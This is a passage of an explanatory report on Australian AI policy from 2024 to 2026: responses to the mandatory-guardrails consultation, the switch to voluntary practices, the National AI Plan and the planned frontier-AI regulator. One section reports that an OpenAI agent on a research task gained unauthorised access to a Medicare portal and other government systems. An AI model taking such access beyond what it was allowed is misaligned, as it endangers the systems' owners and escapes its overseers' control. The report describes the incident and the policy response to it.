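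Others wanted the principles to be more precise. Swinburne University of Technology (2024) preferred principles to a list but thought the draft read more like a set of issues to consider. The Human Technology Institute proposed a matrix that would weigh the severity and likelihood of harm against public benefits, using human rights law to decide what counts as harm. Companies could ask an independent authority to review their own classification. That would remove much of the uncertainty critics complained about without limiting the law to emergencies.

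The plan to cover general-purpose AI drew the sharpest objections. The AIIA argued that many uses, such as customer service chatbots, carry little risk. The University of Sydney did not consider several of its own chatbots and agents risky enough for legislation, and it asked whether the law would cover them or only the underlying models. The department wanted to include the models because they could be used in ways nobody can foresee. That is a reason to put duties on a model's developer, but a much weaker reason to regulate a university's chatbot with a known and limited use. The department referred to general-purpose "models" in some places and "systems" in others, so the university's question had no clear answer.

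The AIIA warned that training-data disclosure would expose trade secrets and would not show a deployer whether a model suited its purpose. It argued that testing the outputs would. This is largely right for judging performance, and guardrail 4 already required testing. But output tests cannot establish whether a developer obtained its data legally, which was also part of guardrail 3's purpose. The department had at least promised, under guardrail 8, to take trade secrets into account.

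The association also opposed compulsory third-party audits, because AI auditors have no agreed professional standards and no body to enforce them. The department had conceded that assessors might be scarce at first. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told Scimex that companies would just hire someone to tick off the requirements on a spreadsheet. He added that the EU's approach had raised costs without improving safety. That claim was premature, because most of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply in September 2024, when he made it.

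Business groups worried about cost and overlap. Ai Group (2024), an employers' association, feared an excessive burden on small and medium businesses, and FinTech Australia's *Mandatory Guardrails For AI In High-Risk Settings Proposals Paper Submission* called for rules that fill gaps in existing laws without duplicating them. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary* welcomed both documents but favoured options that relied on established regulators. The department answered that low-risk AI would stay outside the rules and that small firms might keep simpler records, as in the EU. It is hard to tell how much that would have helped, because the department published no estimate of compliance costs.

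Some critics thought the plan was too weak where the danger was greatest. Noetel wanted obligations aimed at the developers of the most capable models, since Australian businesses have little practical control over those models. *Mandatory Guardrails*, AI safety campaigners' summary of their own submission, argued that a single set of guardrails for all models and companies would regulate some too much, others too little, or both. The campaigners supported the plan's general direction and credited the department with acknowledging catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over AI.

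The department's plan included adversarial testing and the disclosure of training runs, both aimed at advanced models, but set no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. The department noted that most highly capable models come from abroad and concluded that Australia should align with other countries, while the campaigners wanted Australian rules to influence how companies behave worldwide.

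The AIIA and the campaigners objected to the same feature for opposite reasons. An approach like the EU's, with light duties for ordinary general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable, would have partly met both objections. The department had asked about such a split but did not propose one.

### The Senate committee's answer

In late November 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which had been studying AI separately, recommended a broad, dedicated AI Act for high-risk uses in its *Final report* (2024). It wanted principles to define those uses, supported by a list that could be added to later. The list would explicitly include general-purpose models. Startup Daily's *Australian politicians want OpenAI and other artificial intelligence platforms like Meta’s Llama* reported that the committee's Labor chair, Tony Sheldon, named ChatGPT, Llama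 and Gemini as examples. The committee also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work.

A list would settle some of the uncertainty about borderline uses. However, the committee kept the blanket approach that the AIIA and the University of Sydney had criticised. Its recommendations named general-purpose models as a class and did not separate the most capable from the rest.

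Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed in *Dissenting report*. They expected an AI Act to hurt productivity, so they accepted one only as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They considered a list redundant if the principles were robust enough, and they opposed treating all AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk. They still wanted the government to act and called its "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace, but the department had expected their preferred approach, amending existing laws first, to be slow.

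The Australian Government (2026) did not publish its response to the committee until March 2026, three months after it had dropped the mandatory guardrails.

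## What the government decided in 2025 and 2026

Labor won the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. The consultation on mandatory guardrails had closed seven months earlier, and the government had still not decided what to do with them. Over the next eighteen months it replaced the voluntary standard, abandoned the mandatory guardrails, and then announced different compulsory rules for a much smaller group of companies.

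### The Productivity Commission's advice

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had finished checking existing laws for gaps. It made this recommendation in *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*, an interim report of 5 August 2025.

The Commission argued that existing laws already cover many of the harms people fear from AI, such as discrimination and misleading sales claims. It said that where a review finds a gap, the government should first try to amend the existing law, in words that apply to any technology. Rules for AI alone would be a last resort, for cases that existing laws could not cover even if amended. Senators McGrath and Reynolds had taken a similar position in their dissent. The Commission also worried that poorly designed regulation would slow the spread of AI,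 from which it expected large gains.

The Commission put those gains at about A$116 billion over ten years. Drawing on existing studies, it thought AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over the decade. Output per hour worked would then rise by about 4.3%, which is A$116 billion in an economy of roughly A$2.7 trillion. The Commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty. More importantly, the figure estimates what AI might add to the economy and does not measure how much of that the guardrails would cost. It is not evidence that testing a CV scanner for bias is too expensive, so the case for a pause depends on the argument about existing law.

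Other parts of the government had been less confident about existing law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) reported that government consultations had found the regulatory system "not fit for purpose". The 2024–25 budget had funded reviews of consumer, copyright and healthcare laws as they apply to AI, and the health department designed its review to complement the guardrails. The Commission wanted the guardrails to wait for reviews of this kind. In the meantime, people affected by AI in other areas, such as job applicants, would have had only the existing laws, which the consultations had found inadequate.

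### From ten guardrails to six practices

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices. It came in a short version for organisations new to AI and a longer one for governance and technical staff. The aim was to make the advice easier to use, especially for small businesses. Matched by subject, the old guardrails fit into the new practices roughly like this:

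| Practice | Closest guardrails in the 2024 standard |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | 1 (accountability) |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | 7 (challenges by affected people) and 10 (stakeholder engagement) |
| Measure and manage risks | 2 (risk management) |
| Share essential information | 6 (telling users), 8 (supply chain) and 9 (records) |
| Test and monitor | 3 (data and security) and 4 (testing) |
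| Maintain human control | 5 (human oversight) |

Data governance, contestability and record-keeping no longer had separate headings. The guidance also no longer closely matched the mandatory guardrails, although the government had not yet announced that it was dropping them. The longer version included advice for developers, which the first edition of the standard had left for later.

The new guidance replaced the standard, but any guardrail a deployer had already written into a supplier's contract would still bind both parties.

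A shorter list probably helps a business like NewCo, where one manager does everything, but length was only part of the problem. Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey had found low uptake even among the largest organisations, which can afford staff to read a long document. The six practices remained voluntary, and organisations still judged their own systems. Contestability should not have been made less prominent, since most organisations in that survey had no recourse for people harmed by their AI.

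### The National AI Plan

The government dropped the mandatory guardrails on 2 December 2025, when it released its National AI Plan. It planned instead to rely on existing laws and regulators and to add new rules for specific harms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promises protections that are "proportionate, targeted and responsive to emerging AI risks" in *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on risk. The section makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms.

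The plan's main new safety body was the Australian AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave it the job of assessing what new AI systems can do, sharing information and supporting "timely actions" against possible risks. The government pledged A$29.9 million to set it up in 2026, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the institute to help hold technology companies accountable and make sure they obeyed Australian law, which was optimistic because its announced tasks did not include enforcement.

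There is a reasonable case for the decision. Existing laws already apply to everyone, so a regulator can act without anyone first deciding whether a rostering system is "high-risk". A medical device regulator knows more about medical devices than a new AI regulator would. Businesses also avoid a second set of duties, the main concern of industry groups in 2024.

Jake Goldenfein, Christine Parker and Kimberlee Weatherall, three academics who work on technology regulation, were unconvinced by the decision. Weatherall had sat on the government's AI Expert Group. On the day the plan was released, the three called the decision a major reversal and asked who would benefit. They argued that leaving the law largely alone suited the plan's primary goal of attracting international investment in data centres.

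The plan also did not address the government's own January 2024 argument for preventing harm in advance. The new approach was to update laws as harms emerge, which means somebody has to notice the harm first. Professor Davis, an academic quoted by Michael West Media, pointed out that most Australians do not know how often algorithms shape the prices, loans and services they are offered. A person who does not know that an algorithm turned down their loan is unlikely to complain.

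The institute's budget drew criticism too. ADM+S compared it with about A$460 million for the British institute in the United Kingdom's 2025 spending review, A$50 million over five years in Canada and A$11 million a year in Singapore. The British sum is about fifteen times the Australian one, though the two may cover different periods. Spread over three years, the Australian money would roughly match the annual budgets in Canada and Singapore, so the institute was small but not unusually so. The British comparison matters because both countries relied on technical expertise in place of legislation, which gave them a particular reason to pay for it. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* describes how the United Kingdom, like Australia, ended up without a comprehensive AI law and tried to provide technical safeguards through its institute, while South Korea, Japan and Taiwan passed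 new laws.

### The Australian Standards for AI

Seven months later the government returned to compulsory rules. On 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Unlike the similarly named 2024 standard, which is voluntary, the government intends to put these into law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them, with legislation expected in early 2027. The office would also bring together AI work from across government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). This moved the lead role from the industry department, which had written both the voluntary standard and the proposals paper.

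Albanese justified the change mainly in terms of sovereignty and public confidence. He warned against leaving Australia's security "to the control of foreign monopolies" and spoke of AI's need for a "social licence" (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). The first details covered matters that the guardrails had barely touched. Data centres would face rules on energy use, and AI companies would have to compensate Australian artists and writers. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton also promised to keep Australians safe, but the July announcements left open what a developer would have to do before releasing a dangerous model. Even on the government's timetable, a bill would reach parliament more than two years after the proposals paper.

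The following week Ayres, Leigh and Charlton set out a separate list of safety priorities for consumers and workers. Fraser (2026), a commentator at the ADM+S Centre, welcomed the "renewed energy" and listed five:

- a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm
- consultation on a second round of privacy reforms
- AI safety at work
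- consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, where a seller uses data about people to decide what to charge them, and purchases made by AI agents
- a framework for the government's own automated decisions.

The ministers wrote that these priorities "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts", and the list follows the National AI Plan's approach of a separate fix for each area. Several of the concerns behind the guardrails reappear in the list. For example, a framework for automated decisions could give people a way to contest a government decision, but it would not help someone rejected by a private employer's CV scanner. ADM+S supported a legislated duty of care but expected it to address only "some" online harms.

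### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The safety part of the new standards took shape after an incident that the government still did not know about in July. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident states that the model was not public and was doing an internet research task at the time. The agent also reached three other government systems, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

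The direct damage seems to have been small, and Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details. The delay in telling the government caused more anger. OpenAI became aware of the incident in August and told the government in mid-September, so for almost three months officials could not check or repair the affected systems because they did not know an agent had entered them. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government then ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

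The incident made the policy of relying on existing law harder to defend. Five months later, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

On 24 September the prime minister's department began a rapid review of whether Australia's laws, penalties and reporting arrangements could cope with a cyber incident involving AI. A joint parliamentary committee, which had been studying AI since August, sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety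 checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

### The plan for a regulator

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the planned standards would include compulsory safety and security duties, with a new regulator to enforce them. They would apply to every frontier AI company, meaning a developer of the most capable models, that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to:

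- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

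None of this is law. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Some headlines suggest the measures are already law, including White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, but that article refers only to "announced plans".

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Several commit it to little. The third is to "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, and the fourth is to explore legal protections for developers and others who report incidents or near misses. These protections may matter as much as the duty to report, because if a report can be used to punish the company that makes it, staff have a reason to define "incident" as narrowly as they can.

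The eighth recommendation asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, and a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, wanted criminal liability for the people in charge, because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence as described applies to the company, so it would not by itself make those people criminally liable.

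The government published the recommendations without the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the recommendations address what went wrong. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test the models and investigate incidents would come from, and how anyone would know they were competent. The question is fair, because the institute's original A$29.9 million did not come with a duty to evaluate every frontier company's models.

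### How the plan differs from the 2024 guardrails

The November plan has some of the same duties as the mandatory guardrails, but it applies them to far fewer organisations:

| | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
| Testing | Tests before and after deployment, plus a conformity assessment by an assessor yet to be decided | Independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
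| Risk management | For each high-risk system | For serious risks from the company's models |
| Disclosure | To users, the supply chain and, in some cases, the government | Published safety frameworks and rapid incident reports to the government |
| Challenges by affected people | Guardrail 7 | No duty announced |
| Stakeholder engagement | Expected within risk management, though only the voluntary standard had a separate guardrail | No duty announced |

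The November plan would change very little for the job applicant in the 2024 example. The employer using the CV scanner is not a frontier AI company, and the firm selling it probably isn't either. Under the new rules, neither would have to test the scanner for bias, tell applicants about it or hear their complaints. If the scanner runs on a frontier model, the model's developer would have duties, but they concern serious risks and security.

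The new plan suits the June incident better than the 2024 proposals, which relied heavily on a conformity assessment before a system went on the market. The OpenAI model had not reached the market. Security duties that apply throughout development would cover such a model, and a duty to notify the government would address the three months of silence. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the new rules.

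The narrower scope also partly meets the AIIA's and the safety campaigners' objections to treating all general-purpose models alike. However, frontier AI is still hard to define. Government documents describe it as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. That threshold moves with every major release, and a company slightly behind the leaders could reasonably argue that its models fall below it.

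The joint parliamentary committee had released its final report by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, including payments for copyright holders and a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on companies that do so. These conditions would give the government leverage over developers that want Australian data centres. They would not apply to developers that train their models abroad and only sell them in Australia, but the November plan would still cover those developers.
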